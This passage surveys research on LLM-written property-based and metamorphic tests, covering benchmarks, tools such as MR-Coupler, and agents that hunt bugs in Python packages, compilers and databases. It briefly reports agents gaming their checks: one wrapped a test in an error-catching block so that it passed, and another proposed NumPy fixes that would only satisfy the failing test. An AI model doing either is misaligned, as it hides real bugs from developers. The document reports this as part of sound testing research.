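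A much smaller experiment shows where the differences come from. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) used 16 faulty reference solutions from HumanEval, a collection of short programming exercises. These solutions pass HumanEval's standard tests but fail a larger set. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote property tests and example tests for each one.

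| | Faulty programs detected |
| --- | --- |
| Example tests | 11 of 16 (68.75%) |
| Property tests | 11 of 16 (68.75%) |
| Either kind | 13 of 16 (81.25%) |

Property tests and example tests each caught two programs that the other missed. One of the two that only property tests caught calculates Fibonacci numbers too slowly. The property test failed because its generator drew inputs up to 100 and the program timed out, whereas the example tests only went up to 35. The property itself only required the result not to be negative, and the program never violated it. An example test with the input 100 would also have caught the program.

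A function that should return one value for prime numbers and another for all other numbers returned the wrong value for zero and negative numbers. The example tests found the bug because they included 0, −1 and −7, while the property tests missed it because they all drew numbers from 1 upwards.

With so few programs, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference between the methods. Tanaka and colleagues also discarded any test that was itself wrong, which removed one disadvantage of example tests. They discarded 48 of the 468 example tests (10%) and 7 of the 146 property tests (5%). A programmer who does not yet know whether the code is correct would first have to find the wrong tests.

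### Faults found per test

A widely quoted figure seems to favour property tests far more strongly. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) evaluated the tests of 40 Python projects using *mutants*, copies of a program with one deliberate fault each. On average, a property-based test detected about 50 times as many mutants as a unit test, which checks one small part of a program and is usually an example test.

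*Teralizer* (2025) includes a simple case where generated inputs help. An absolute-value function returns `x` if `x >= 0` and `-x` otherwise, and a mutant changes the condition to `x == 0`. A test that checks only the input 0 still passes, but a property test would soon try a positive number such as 5, for which the mutant returns −5.

But the ratio is per test, and projects usually have many more unit tests than property tests. Suppose a project has 1,000 unit tests that together detect 300 mutants, and five property tests that together detect 75. The property tests average 15 mutants each and the unit tests 0.3, a ratio of 50, but the unit tests detect four times as many mutants in total.

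*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) reports that unit tests in Ravi and Coblenz's study caught 1,365 of the 1,610 mutants that either kind of test caught, while property tests caught 467. Unit tests caught more mutants than property tests in 32 of the 40 projects. Only property tests caught the other 245 mutants, so the property tests were not redundant.

A per-test ratio also ignores how long each test takes to write. A property test requires someone to find a rule and write a generator, while an example test may take a minute. A team deciding how to spend its next hour needs to know how many new faults each kind of test would find in that hour.

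The two measures diverged widely in Canedo's own case, an air traffic control simulator with 12 sets of property tests and a larger collection of handwritten ones. Per test, the property tests were 6 to 33 times as efficient. But of 366 mutants, the property tests caught only three that the handwritten tests missed, while the handwritten tests caught 64 that the property tests missed. One reason is that some properties used the code under test to calculate the expected value, so a fault changed both sides of the comparison. These results come from one system with tests by one person, so they mainly show what can happen.

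Mutants also differ from the bugs in PBT-Bench. Ravi and Coblenz found that 76% of the mutants that property tests detected turned up within the first 20 inputs, and that tests that look for exceptions, check types or check whether a collection contains an item were over 19 times as effective as other kinds of property test. Such tests make it easy to detect a fault that crashes the program. The nightly job raises no exception and returns an amount of the right type, so it would pass the exception and type checks.

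### Programs that pass their example tests

In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* (2026), Holloway, Wang and colleagues took programs that had passed example tests and checked them against properties, using a method they call X-PBT. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote programs for two sets of short exercises, and language models wrote the properties. Of the programs that passed the example tests, 2.8% to 15.3% failed a property. On one set of exercises, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that also passed a larger, hidden test suite still failed a property.

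A model that writes properties for its own code might repeat its misunderstanding of the exercise in the property, or it might be unusually good at testing its own style of code. Holloway and colleagues therefore had the models take turns writing the properties, and the failure rates didn't depend on whether a model was testing its own code. This doesn't rule out misunderstandings that all the models share.

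A failed property can also mean the property is wrong. The researchers audited the failures by hand and found that 26% exposed bugs in the exercises' reference solutions. If a hidden test takes its expected results from a faulty reference solution, a program with the same fault will pass and a correct one may fail. Properties derived from the exercise description don't have that weakness. But this comparison starts with programs that passed the example tests, so it can't show how many faults properties would miss.

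Experiments with weaker models found larger gaps. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025) tested programs written by StarCoder and CodeLlama, two early coding models. Of these programs, 30% to 32% satisfied only some of their properties, and 18% to 23% failed outright. The properties also omitted 9% to 13% of the constraints. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such exercises, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

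*Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates what properties miss. Its system, Property-Generated Solver, adds property checks to a program, finds a short input that breaks one, and gives the result to a model to repair. In one experiment, 25.3% of the programs returned wrong answers. With the checks added, about half of these stopped with a failed assertion, while the rest, 12.6% of all the programs, still returned a wrong answer without breaking any property. The system also usefully combines properties with example tests by discarding any property that contradicts the tests supplied with the exercise.

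He and colleagues also found that properties help models repair code. They described the same failure to a model either as a wrong result for one input or as a broken rule. The share of hard programming problems solved rose from 28.1% to 32.0% when they described the wrong result, and to 36.2% when they described the broken rule. Most of the models were older and smaller than those now in use, so newer ones may need less help.

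### Whether the bugs were chosen to suit properties

PBT-Bench can be criticized for including only bugs that properties can find, a restriction the paper acknowledges. Every bug had to violate a documented rule that a Hypothesis test can express, leave the library's existing tests passing, and not depend on files, network connections or clocks. Many real bugs, such as a misplaced button or a wrong database setting, would not qualify.

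A later step also put example tests at a disadvantage. Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1 attempted every candidate problem with the open-ended prompt, and the researchers removed or redesigned any problem where both models found all the bugs. This removed problems where example tests worked especially well, and there was no matching step for property tests. The two models' scores with example tests are therefore probably lower than they would have been on the original candidates.

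Some selection choices made the bugs harder for property tests to find. The researchers left out libraries' main encoding and decoding functions because a simple round-trip property would have found bugs there too easily. Only 18% of the bugs in the final set concern round trips. Sonnet found 76.7% of the bugs with example tests, so the selection still left most of them findable that way.

Jing and colleagues reply that a benchmark of property testing has to use bugs that properties could find. That is reasonable for comparing agents, which is their main purpose, but it makes the benchmark less suitable for comparing kinds of test. The average gain of nine points is probably higher than it would be for ordinary bugs. Tanaka and colleagues selected their programs for edge cases, not for properties, and found no difference, though their sample was very small.

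### Flaws that depend on the path

None of these experiments isolates path-dependent flaws. That would require planting faults in just one of several equivalent routes, then comparing example tests with path-equivalence tests that took the same effort to write. The closest category in PBT-Bench is a set of 94 bugs that break a rule spanning several operations or several runs. Average recall over both prompts and the eight original models was 51% for these bugs, compared with 60% for bugs that depend on several conditions and 66% for bugs that depend on one.

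Averaging the models' results separately for each prompt gives a less encouraging picture for property tests:

| What triggers the bug | Number of bugs | Example tests | Property tests | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One condition on the input | 87 | 59% | 73% | 14 |
| Several conditions at once | 184 | 55% | 66% | 11 |
| Several operations or runs | 94 | 48% | 55% | 7 |

The property tests gained least over example tests on the bugs that most resemble path-dependent flaws. One likely reason is that adding `@given` to a test generates inputs for the calls its author thought of but adds no new calls. Opus 4.8 was an exception, with its largest gain on the cross-operation bugs, where recall rose from 25.5% to 75.6%. However, it had stopped early with example tests, so the gain may again be due to more thorough testing.

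One PBT-Bench bug, in the two-way dictionary library bidict, is a path-dependent flaw in the strict sense, although PBT-Bench classifies it under several conditions. The library's `update` method adds new entries to an existing bidict. When the new entries come from another bidict, the method can take a faster route that is only correct if the existing bidict is empty. The planted bug removes the check that it is empty, so the new entries replace the old ones.

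No model found this bug reliably under either prompt. Yet it is not a rare case, since about 70% of ordinary generated inputs trigger it once a test takes the faster route. The agents just rarely passed `update` another bidict. A path-equivalence test makes that choice explicit:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers(), min_size=2, unique=True))
def test_update_accepts_either_type(numbers):
    old = {n: n for n in numbers[:1]}
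    new = {n: n for n in numbers[1:]}
    a, b = bidict(old), bidict(old)
    a.update(new)            # entries from an ordinary dictionary
    b.update(bidict(new))    # the same entries from a bidict
    assert a == b
```

With the numbers 0 and 1, `a` ends up with both entries and `b` with only the second. An example test with the same two calls would also have found the bug. The important step was listing the routes, which an agent can do whichever kind of test it writes.

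Shukla and colleagues found similar flaws in 25 applications that agents had built from written requirements. In a photo-sharing application, following a public account should take effect immediately. Their test checked this for six histories between two users and failed for one. In that history, the first user had asked to follow the account while it was private, and the account had then become public. When the user tried to follow it again, the request remained pending. An example test with two new users would have passed.

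A chat application had two copies of the rule for removing a member. One decided whether to show the button and the other whether to carry out the removal, and they disagreed when the two members had equal rank. Both of the researchers' methods found the disagreement. The method that derived its properties from the code alone required only that the copies agree, and the agent using it proposed changing the correct copy. The agent that started from the written requirements, which allow a member to remove someone of equal rank, proposed the right fix.

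## Having a tool or model propose the metamorphic relations

In the chat application, only the written requirements could settle which copy of the rule was wrong, so it matters where a relation comes from. Relations can also come from existing tests, from the structure of the code or, in a few fields, from mathematics. Tools can do much of the collecting, but the sources support a relation to different degrees:

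| Source | Example | What supports the relation | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person who knows the business | The job refunds 5.00 more than the customer's route | The owner can decide that it is right | Cases that nobody has thought of |
| An existing test | Staff and customer cancellations of one test order refund the same amount | A programmer once expected it | Whether it holds for other orders |
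| Documentation | "We refund every cancelled order in full" | The shop has promised it | What vague wording means, and whether it is still current |
| Code structure | Three functions set an order to "cancelled", so their refunds should match | The functions are related | Whether anyone meant them to match |
| Mathematics | A larger order is never cheaper to ship by the cheapest method | A proof | Whether the program is solving that problem |

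### Relations hidden in existing tests

Programmers often write metamorphic relations without calling them that. A test in iText, a library for PDF files, measures the width of the word "wow", sets it in bold and checks that it has not become narrower. The same should be true of any text. *MR-Scout* (Xu, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that looks for such tests. It selects tests that call methods of one class on at least two inputs and have an assertion relating the inputs and outputs of those calls. It then turns the fixed value, such as "wow", into a parameter so that a generator can supply others, and drops relations that work poorly on new inputs.

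The tool found more than 11,000 such tests in 701 open-source projects. The researchers checked 164 of them by hand, and 97% contained a relation. But a relation taken from one example may need a precondition that the example doesn't include. Another of these tests pushes the number 3 onto a stack and checks that the next pop returns 3. The same check could fail on correct code if the stack has a fixed size and is already full.

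Tests that contain relations are also rare, at about 1% of the tests studied. They compare only what a programmer already thought to compare, so they are unlikely to cover a code path that everyone forgot.

### Pairs of related methods

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MR-COUPLER*, describe a tool by largely the same researchers that starts from the program's code. Given a target method, MR-Coupler goes through the other methods in its class and keeps those that show at least one of three signs of *functional coupling*:

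- Their signatures are similar. The two methods have the same name, or they share a word in their names and a parameter or return type.
- Their calls are related. One method calls the other, or both call the same function.
- They share data. One writes a field that the other reads, or both read or write the same field.

This cuts an average of 30 candidates per target method to about seven.

Two routes to the same outcome are likely to show these signs. The shop's three routes all have "cancel" in their names, request a refund from the payment company, and write the order's status and total refund. The nightly job's bug is that it never reads the earlier refunds, but it still writes the total, so the shared field would connect it to the customer's route. One pair in the paper is this kind of path-equivalence relation. A function that converts text to bytes has two versions, one that takes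 a character set and one that uses the default. If the caller passes the default to the first version, both must return the same bytes.

The signs also connect methods that should not agree, such as `refund` and `cancel`, so MR-Coupler has a language model work out the relation. The prompt contains the code of both methods, the signs that connect them, an outline of the class, a template for the test, and up to three examples of how existing tests call each method. If the test does not run, the model gets the error message and tries again.

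For the pair `encryptText` and `decryptText`, the natural relation is that decrypting an encrypted text gives back the original. In a faulty version, `encryptText` ignores the key it receives and uses a default one. Its output looks like any other scrambled text, but the round trip fails with every key except the default.

### Filtering out invalid tests

The model may propose a relation that is not true, so MR-Coupler has it write ten more inputs for each test. The tool then runs them on the program and on a mutant. A true relation should hold more often on the real program than on a damaged copy. The paper gives two examples:

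| Proposed relation | Inputs that pass on the program | Inputs that pass on the mutant | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decrypting an encrypted text returns the text | 80% | 20% | Keep |
| Encryption gives the same result with or without a custom alphabet | 20% | 100% | Discard |

In the second row, the mutant ignores the custom alphabet, so the proposed relation describes the faulty program better than the correct one. MR-Coupler also keeps a test if every input passes on both versions, since the mutant may not have affected the test.

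This filter relies on the program being mostly right, which is a problem when the program contains the fault the test should find. Suppose the relation is that the website and the nightly job refund the same amount, and four of ten generated orders have no earlier refund. On the shop's real code, only those four pass. If the mutant removes the subtraction of earlier refunds from the website's route, both routes overpay by the same amount and all ten orders pass. The filter would discard the relation, although it is correct, because its pass rate is 40% on the real code and 100% on the mutant.

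Xu and colleagues found the same trade-off. With their best model, the filter reduced false alarms from 9.4% to 5.5% of runnable metamorphic tests. It also reduced the number of real bugs found from 24 to 22, and the share of generated tests that revealed a bug from 14.1% to 7.8%. The trade-off is worthwhile for someone testing a whole codebase, but someone who already suspects that two routes disagree should also look at the discarded tests.

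### What MR-Coupler found

Xu and colleagues tried the tool on 100 methods from 55 Java projects, and separately on 50 real bugs. For comparison, they asked the same four models directly for eight metamorphic tests per method. They counted a test as valid if it ran, related at least two calls, and passed on the project's latest version, which they assumed to be correct.

| Model | Valid tests, asked directly | Valid tests, MR-Coupler | Bugs found, asked directly | Bugs found, MR-Coupler |
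| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.7% | 71.8% | 4 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Qwen3-coder-Flash | 47.5% | 81.0% | 5 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.6% | 84.9% | 7 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Think | 55.4% | 83.6% | 7 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

The pairing step and the extra inputs accounted for most of the gain in bugs found. The best model found 22 bugs with both, 12 without the pairing step, and 13 without the extra inputs. The models are more than a year old, so a current one might need less help.

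A test that checks nothing useful can also pass, so two people read a sample of 100 tests. They judged 89 correct and eight incorrect, and could not decide on the other three. "Correct" only meant that the test would not raise a false alarm. MR-Coupler found 22 of the 50 bugs, which is a good result, but it doesn't mean that the tool would find 44% of the bugs in an ordinary program, because metamorphic tests written by people had already exposed all 50 and the researchers told the tool which method contained each one. It often missed bugs in complicated business logic, where the code of two methods was not enough to show what the program was supposed to do.

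For the shop, the most serious limitation is that MR-Coupler only pairs methods within one class. The customer's route, the support screen and the nightly job would normally be in different classes, so MR-Coupler wouldn't compare them. Xu and colleagues leave such pairs to future work because pairing across classes produces many more candidates. A programmer who has already listed the entry points that can cancel an order doesn't need to search all those candidates, and can give each pair of entry points to a model. The experiments cost up to $0.40 per method, so cost is unlikely to be an obstacle.

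### How often proposed relations are wrong

Models have done poorly at proposing relations when given little to work from. Xu and colleagues report that *Can Large Language Models Discover Metamorphic Relations?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 37 programs and found that only 29.9% to 43.8% of the proposed relations were valid. The models rediscovered 4.6% to 38.6% of the relations already known. In an earlier study, Luu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to propose relations for nine systems and found most of the proposals vague or incorrect.

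Zheng and colleagues cover both studies in their survey and conclude that language models may replace the problem of finding relations with a "validity bottleneck", the problem of telling which ones are true. The models also found valid relations that human testers had overlooked, so their proposals are useful if someone checks them.

The survey also describes more careful methods that did better. In one study, the model had information about the field, checked its own proposals and received feedback from experts. For a program used in thermal-hydraulic safety design, it proposed all 44 relations that experts had identified, plus 24 others.

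Documentation helps for a similar reason. Shin, Pastore and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models*, point out that a model relying on its training data can only propose relations for software that data covers. Their approach starts from a system's requirements and has the model translate each relation into executable form. A new system has requirements even if no model was trained on it. When a test fails, the programmer can also check whether the model interpreted the underlying requirement correctly.

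### Rewriting the specification instead

In *LLM Assisted Coding with Metamorphic Specification Mutation Agent*, Akhond and Uddin (2025) use metamorphic relations before the code exists. Their agent, CodeMetaAgent, paraphrases a task's description, translates it, negates it or breaks it into steps, in ways that should preserve its meaning. It then has a model write the program.

On two sets of short exercises, the share of programs that were correct on the first attempt rose by 2 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model, but the agent used four to five times as many tokens. Some of the gain may come from having several descriptions to work from rather than from any of them being better. On one set, Qwen3-Coder solved 78% of the exercises within five attempts using either the original description or the step-by-step version alone, and 84% using all the versions. Its first-attempt success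 fell from 76% to 35% with the negated version alone, so the rewriting evidently often changed the meaning or at least obscured it.

CodeMetaAgent also derives new tests from existing ones. For example, if a function computes a result for each number in a list and adds up the results, reordering the list must not change the total. Between 75.5% and 93.1% of these derived tests were correct, compared with 72.1% to 89.5% of tests that the same models wrote from the description. Many of its relations hold only for some functions. Swapping two inputs doesn't change their sum, but swapping the amounts on an order with 50.00 paid and 20.00 refunded produces an order with more refunded than paid.

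The agent removes wrong tests by running them on a program known to be correct, but a programmer testing new code doesn't have such a program. Akhond and Uddin measured how much of the code the tests executed, which rose from about 99.4% to at most 99.8%. They didn't measure how many bugs the tests found.

### Relations that come with a proof

An optimization model describes a planning problem by listing the quantities to choose, the constraints on them and the objective to minimise. A program called a solver then finds the best plan. Language models can write optimization models from a plain description, but a faulty optimization model often still runs and returns a believable answer. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) check these models against relations they prove must hold for every correct model.

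One of their examples is a bakery that supplies four stores from up to three depots. A store called S2 requires 110 crates a week, and the Brook depot has a capacity of 190. The cheapest plan costs $2,760. Suppose a generated model mixes up the two numbers, so that Brook's capacity is 110 and S2 requires 190. Its cheapest plan costs $3,780, which nobody would recognise as wrong without knowing the right answer. The tester now raises S2's requirement in the description by 100 crates and solves both models again:

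| | S2 requires 110 crates | S2 requires 210 crates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct model | $2,760 | $3,900 |
| Model with the two numbers mixed up | $3,780 | $3,310 |

The faulty model uses the new number as Brook's capacity, so a larger requirement makes its plan cheaper. That is impossible in a correct model. Let X(r) be the set of plans that deliver at least r crates to S2. Any plan that delivers at least 210 crates also delivers at least 110, so

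> X(210) ⊆ X(110), and therefore the lowest cost in X(210) ≥ the lowest cost in X(110).

Li and Hai's tests caught this mix-up without knowing either correct cost.

Other relations come from symmetry and duality. If two activities have identical roles, swapping all their numbers must leave the best result unchanged. Duality theory shows that when quantities can be fractional, the lowest cost is a convex function of the amount required. For example, if the lowest cost is $1,000 for 100 crates and $2,400 for 200, it can be at most $1,700 for 150.

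It is easy to propose a similar relation that is false. We can prove only that reducing a capacity never improves the result, and sometimes the result doesn't change. An earlier tester cut a capacity to a thousandth of its value and flagged the model if the result changed by less than 5%, on the theory that a capacity ought to matter. The bakery's best plan doesn't use the Aston depot, so this tester flagged the correct model when cutting Aston's capacity had no effect. Across 326 correct models, it flagged 54.9%, while Li and Hai's tests flagged none.

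### Faults that these relations cannot detect

Li and Hai also prove that their tests cannot detect certain faults:

- Multiplying the whole cost by a positive constant changes no comparison that the tests make. It is harmless, because the cheapest plan remains the cheapest.
- An extra constraint is undetectable if it never restricts the plan in any case that the tests try.
- If one number is wrong by a constant factor, such as a price in cents instead of dollars, tests that vary only that number cannot detect it, because the cost still moves in the right direction. Exchanging two interchangeable activities can reveal it.

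In the experiments, the tests detected none of the faults of the first two kinds. They detected 38.8% of the faults in which a single number was wrong by a factor of ten, nearly all through exchanges.

Missing constraints are a more practical concern. The tests found 42.9% of the omissions when given a trusted list of the constraints the model should contain, and none without one. In the bakery's description, a depot can ship only if it is operated. If the model omits this constraint for Brook, its solution ships Brook's crates without including the $610 a week to run the depot. The cost then falls to $2,150, but every test still passes.

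The proofs also assume that the tester knows the role of each number. In practice a language model reads the roles from the description, and if it misreads one, even a proven relation can cause a false alarm. On one benchmark, 562 generated optimization models gave the correct best value, and the tests flagged 155 of them. Li and Hai reviewed all 155, partly with a language model's help. In 119 cases (77%), the optimization model was faithful to the description and the language model had misread a role, for example by treating an amount per unit as a total requirement. The other 36 had real defects, though in 31 of those the defect was not what triggered the flag.

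### What a failure shows when the relation is uncertain

If a relation may itself be wrong, a failed test shows a disagreement between the program and the relation, and not yet a bug. The share of valid relations makes a large difference to how much work follows. Suppose a model proposes 100 relations, the program breaks one in 20 of the valid ones, and half of the invalid ones fail:

| Valid relations | Bugs revealed | False alarms | Share of failures that are bugs |
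| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 of 100 | 2 | 30 | 6% |
| 80 of 100 | 4 | 10 | 29% |

Even with 80 valid relations, most failures are false alarms. An agent that changes the program after every failure would damage correct code more often than it repaired a fault. The agent should first say where the relation came from. If a requirement supports the relation, the agent can propose a fix and quote the requirement. If the relation comes only from the code, the agent should report both results and ask which is right: "After an earlier refund of 20.00, the website refunds 30.00 and the nightly job refunds 50.00."

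A pass can mislead too, since a relation that a model derives only from the nightly job's code may simply describe the fault.

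## Agents testing real software: bugs found, false alarms and how to judge a failure

In a study of ten large programs, about 30% of the failures from one agent's tests revealed real bugs. When the same researchers filtered such failures before reporting them, maintainers confirmed nearly all the reports they answered. A programmer who runs an agent without that filtering can expect a rate closer to 30%.

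### An agent that tests Python packages

The agent came from Maaz and colleagues, who ran it on 100 popular Python packages in 2025. It consists of a long prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it works in six steps:

1. Work out whether the target is a module, a file or a single function.
2. Read the target's code and documentation, and the code that calls it.
3. Propose properties that the code claims to have, for example in a comment or in a docstring (a description inside the code).
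4. Write Hypothesis tests for the most promising properties.
5. Run the tests and triage the results, which means sorting likely bugs from false alarms.
6. Write a report on each likely bug, with the test, the shrunk input, a short script that reproduces the failure and, where possible, a fix.

Reading the callers shows which inputs are realistic. If every screen in the shop rejects negative amounts, a test that sends a refund of −5.00 directly to the refund function will raise a false alarm. When the agent can't generate exactly the valid inputs, its instructions are to leave out some valid inputs rather than include invalid ones. This reduces false alarms, but the tests may miss bugs that only the omitted inputs would reveal.

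When a test fails, the agent checks whether the failure repeats, whether callers could supply the input and whether the code is really meant to have the property. If it finds a false alarm, it revises the test and runs it again. The agent also has to question tests that pass. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a test that passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. After the agent noticed this and removed the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a bug.

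The researchers chose 30 of the packages by hand and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent used Claude Opus 4.1 to examine 933 modules and wrote 984 bug reports. It reported at least one bug in 84% of the modules, which seems high for such widely used software.

To estimate how many of the 984 reports were valid, the researchers had Opus 4.1 score them all and drew 50 at random from the top 80%. Two of the researchers judged that 28 of the 50 (56%) described valid bugs, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 70%. Only 16 (32%) were both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. The share of valid reports among all 984 is probably somewhat lower than 56%, because the sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth. The paper describes a random draw, but the researchers' blog post says they "manually selected" the 50, which would make the estimate less dependable.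 The two reviewers disagreed fairly often before they discussed the reports, so validity is partly a matter of judgement.

The researchers then wrote a better scoring guide and reviewed all 21 reports that got full marks from the model. Eighteen were valid and 17 were worth reporting. The sample is small, but it suggests that someone with time to read only 20 reports should have a model rank all the reports first. A valid bug may still matter little to maintainers. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) found that agents mostly report real bugs, but not the ones maintainers go on to fix.

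The whole run cost $5,474 in model fees, or $5.56 per report. Maaz and colleagues divide the cost per report by 56% to get about $10 per valid bug. If none of the lowest-scoring reports were valid, the figure would be about $12. Neither figure includes reviewers' time.

### A bug in NumPy's random numbers

One of the valid reports concerned `numpy.random.wald`, a function in the numerical library NumPy that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. Every number from this distribution is positive. Anthropic's *Property-Based Testing*, a transcript of one run, shows the agent reading the function's documentation and existing tests, which require both of its parameters, a mean and a scale, to be greater than zero. It then wrote this test, shown here in a slightly shortened form:

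```python
positive = st.floats(min_value=1e-10, max_value=1e6)

@given(mean=positive, scale=positive, size=st.integers(1, 1000))
def test_wald_all_outputs_positive(mean, scale, size):
    samples = np.random.wald(mean, scale, size)
    assert np.all(samples > 0)
```

The test failed with a mean of 265,150 and a scale of 0.00390625. The agent tried these values in a separate script, and two of the ten numbers drawn were exactly zero. In another run, with a mean of 100 million, the function returned negative numbers.

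The Hypothesis developers traced the fault to catastrophic cancellation, a loss of accuracy when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. A computer keeps only about 16 significant digits of each number, so if the two agree in nearly all of them, their computed difference is mostly rounding error. In Python, for example, `(1e16 + 1) - 1e16` gives 0.0 instead of 1. When the correct result is very small, the error can make the computed result zero or negative.

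The agent found a real bug but proposed the wrong fix. In one run it suggested replacing any negative result with zero, and in the other, replacing any result that wasn't positive with the smallest positive number. Either change would have satisfied the test that prompted it but left the calculation just as inaccurate. The researchers instead rewrote the formula, which reduced the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude, and NumPy included the correction in version 2.3.4.

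This was one of the first five bugs that the researchers reported to maintainers. They sent patches with four of the reports. Projects merged three of the patches, and the fourth was still pending when the paper appeared. The fifth report, which had no patch, was the false alarm about Easter dates that don't fall on a Sunday. For later reports, the researchers hired three experts to review the bugs and dropped any bug that one of them doubted. The experts spent an average of one hour on each bug.

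### Ten programs in five fields

A Python function is easy to call from a test, so success with Python packages doesn't show that agents can test other kinds of software. Naziri and colleagues therefore tried the same agent on ten programs, most of which take their input as text in a language of their own:

| Field | Programs | What a test has to generate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep learning libraries | JAX, PyTorch | Arrays of numbers |
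| Databases | PostgreSQL, ArangoDB | Queries |
| System software | OpenSSH, cronie | Configuration files |
| Compilers | GCC, Clang | C and C++ programs |
| Language-model servers | vLLM, SGLang | Prompts, settings and Python values |

The researchers compared the agent with Proptest-AI, a simpler tool that prompts a model with one function's documentation, first for properties and then for tests. Proptest-AI doesn't run its tests, so it can't correct them. Both tools tested the same 30 features of each program, once with Claude Opus 5 and once with GLM-5.3-Flash, a much cheaper model. For the databases, system software and compilers, they also supplied a short piece of code that runs the program and returns its output, which took about half an hour per field to write.

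With Opus 5, the agent and Proptest-AI each cost about $2.20 per feature. The agent wrote about a third as many tests, but they reached more of the code in seven of the ten programs. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the agent's tests reached more code than Proptest-AI's in all ten programs, and the agent's whole run cost $13 instead of $671. Both tools reached less code with this model than with Opus 5.

The researchers then ran the Opus 5 tests for 30 minutes per program, grouped identical failures and judged a random sample of 30 from each tool. They counted a failure as real if it broke documented behaviour, exposed a security defect or showed that two implementations of the same specification behaved differently.

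| | Agent | Proptest-AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct failures | 627 | 1,298 |
| Real failures in a sample of 30 | 9 (30%) | 4 (13%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 17% to 48% | 5% to 30% |
| Estimated real failures in total | 190 (104 to 300) | 170 (69 to 385) |

The intervals overlap, so these samples can't establish that the agent's failures are more often real. The estimated totals are also nearly the same. If the estimates are roughly right, the practical difference is that the agent's tests produced about 440 false alarms and Proptest-AI's produced about 1,130.

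### Why maintainers see far fewer false alarms

Naziri and colleagues also used the agent with Opus 5 for a longer bug hunt on 742 features. After running the tests for an hour per feature, they had a second agent discard false alarms and merge failures with the same cause. The researchers then read candidate bugs themselves, reproduced them on the newest version of the program and filed 180 reports.

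| Outcome | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| Duplicate of a bug that someone else had reported | 44 |
| New bug, confirmed by the maintainers | 65 |
| Rejected | 3 |
| Still waiting for an answer | 68 |

Excluding duplicates, maintainers have confirmed 65 of the 68 reports they answered, or 96%. If they rejected every unanswered report, the confirmed share of the 136 would fall to 48%. The unanswered reports are unevenly spread and include 26 of the 32 database reports.

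The duplicates are also real bugs, but they had already been reported. To make sure the model hadn't seen those reports in training, the researchers counted a known bug only if its first public report came after the model's training data. Of the 44 duplicates, 36 were in vLLM and SGLang.

The 96% and the 30% differ mainly because an agent and then a person removed most of the false alarms before filing. Merging failures also matters, since one misunderstood rule can cause dozens of failures but at most one report. The 96% doesn't show how many real bugs were lost, because nobody reviewed the failures that the second agent discarded.

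Long, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *LogicHunter*, generated tests for LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, three toolkits for building AI agents. Two developers classified 1,000 of the failures by hand, and 28 were real bugs, so a person reading the failures in random order would read about 36 for each real bug.

The researchers then gave the failures to an agent that could search the documentation, read the code and run experiments. The agent flagged a failure only if four separate sessions all called it a bug. On average, 91% of the flagged failures were real, but the agent missed 28% of the real bugs (about eight of 28). When the same model saw only the test and the error message, 12% of the failures it flagged were real. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from looking for evidence, which suggests that an agent should have to cite evidence before it calls a failure a bug.

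### Where the properties came from

Naziri and colleagues also examined a sample of 500 of the agent's tests. The property came from documentation in 78% of them and from code in 14%. These percentages are approximate because two language models did the labelling, and they agreed on the source only 75% of the time in a check of 100 tests.

The main oracle checked a condition on a single result in 54% of the tests and compared two runs or two implementations, as a path-equivalence relation does, in 41%. Comparisons were most common for databases and deep learning libraries, at 51% each. So agents write comparisons without special instructions, although the study doesn't show how many of these comparisons were between two routes that a user could take.

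The oracles mattered because 156 of the 180 reported bugs were wrong results, like the Clang and PostgreSQL disagreements described earlier. The other 24 were crashes, hangs or unexpected errors. In another wrong-result case, the agent's test compared ArangoDB's text replacement function with Python's and showed that ArangoDB's returned "null" instead of an empty string when it had no text to search.

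Some documented properties are hard to test because the program doesn't show the relevant behaviour, a problem called low *observability*. In cronie, for example, each line of a schedule file is either a setting or a job, and the manual explains which is which. But cronie doesn't report how it read a line. Because cronie allows at most 1,000 settings, the agent wrote 1,000 settings followed by the line it wanted to test. If cronie reported an error, it had read that line as another setting.

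That was ingenious, but it only worked because the model had information about an unrelated limit. A programmer who controls the code can more easily make the behaviour visible. If the shop promises to stop a parcel before it refunds the order, the final state doesn't show which happened first, but a test can check the sequence if both steps write to a log.

### Comparison with specialised fuzzers

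Compilers and databases have *fuzzers*, tools that generate huge numbers of inputs, usually to look for crashes. Naziri and colleagues ran several fuzzers for 12 hours and compared how much code they reached with how much the agent's tests reached. The agent's tests reached 73% to 79% as much code as the best fuzzer on the two compilers and 85% as much on PostgreSQL. On PyTorch, they reached slightly more code than the better of two fuzzers. The comparison on compilers and PostgreSQL favours the fuzzers because they exercised the whole program, while the agent's tests exercised 30 features.

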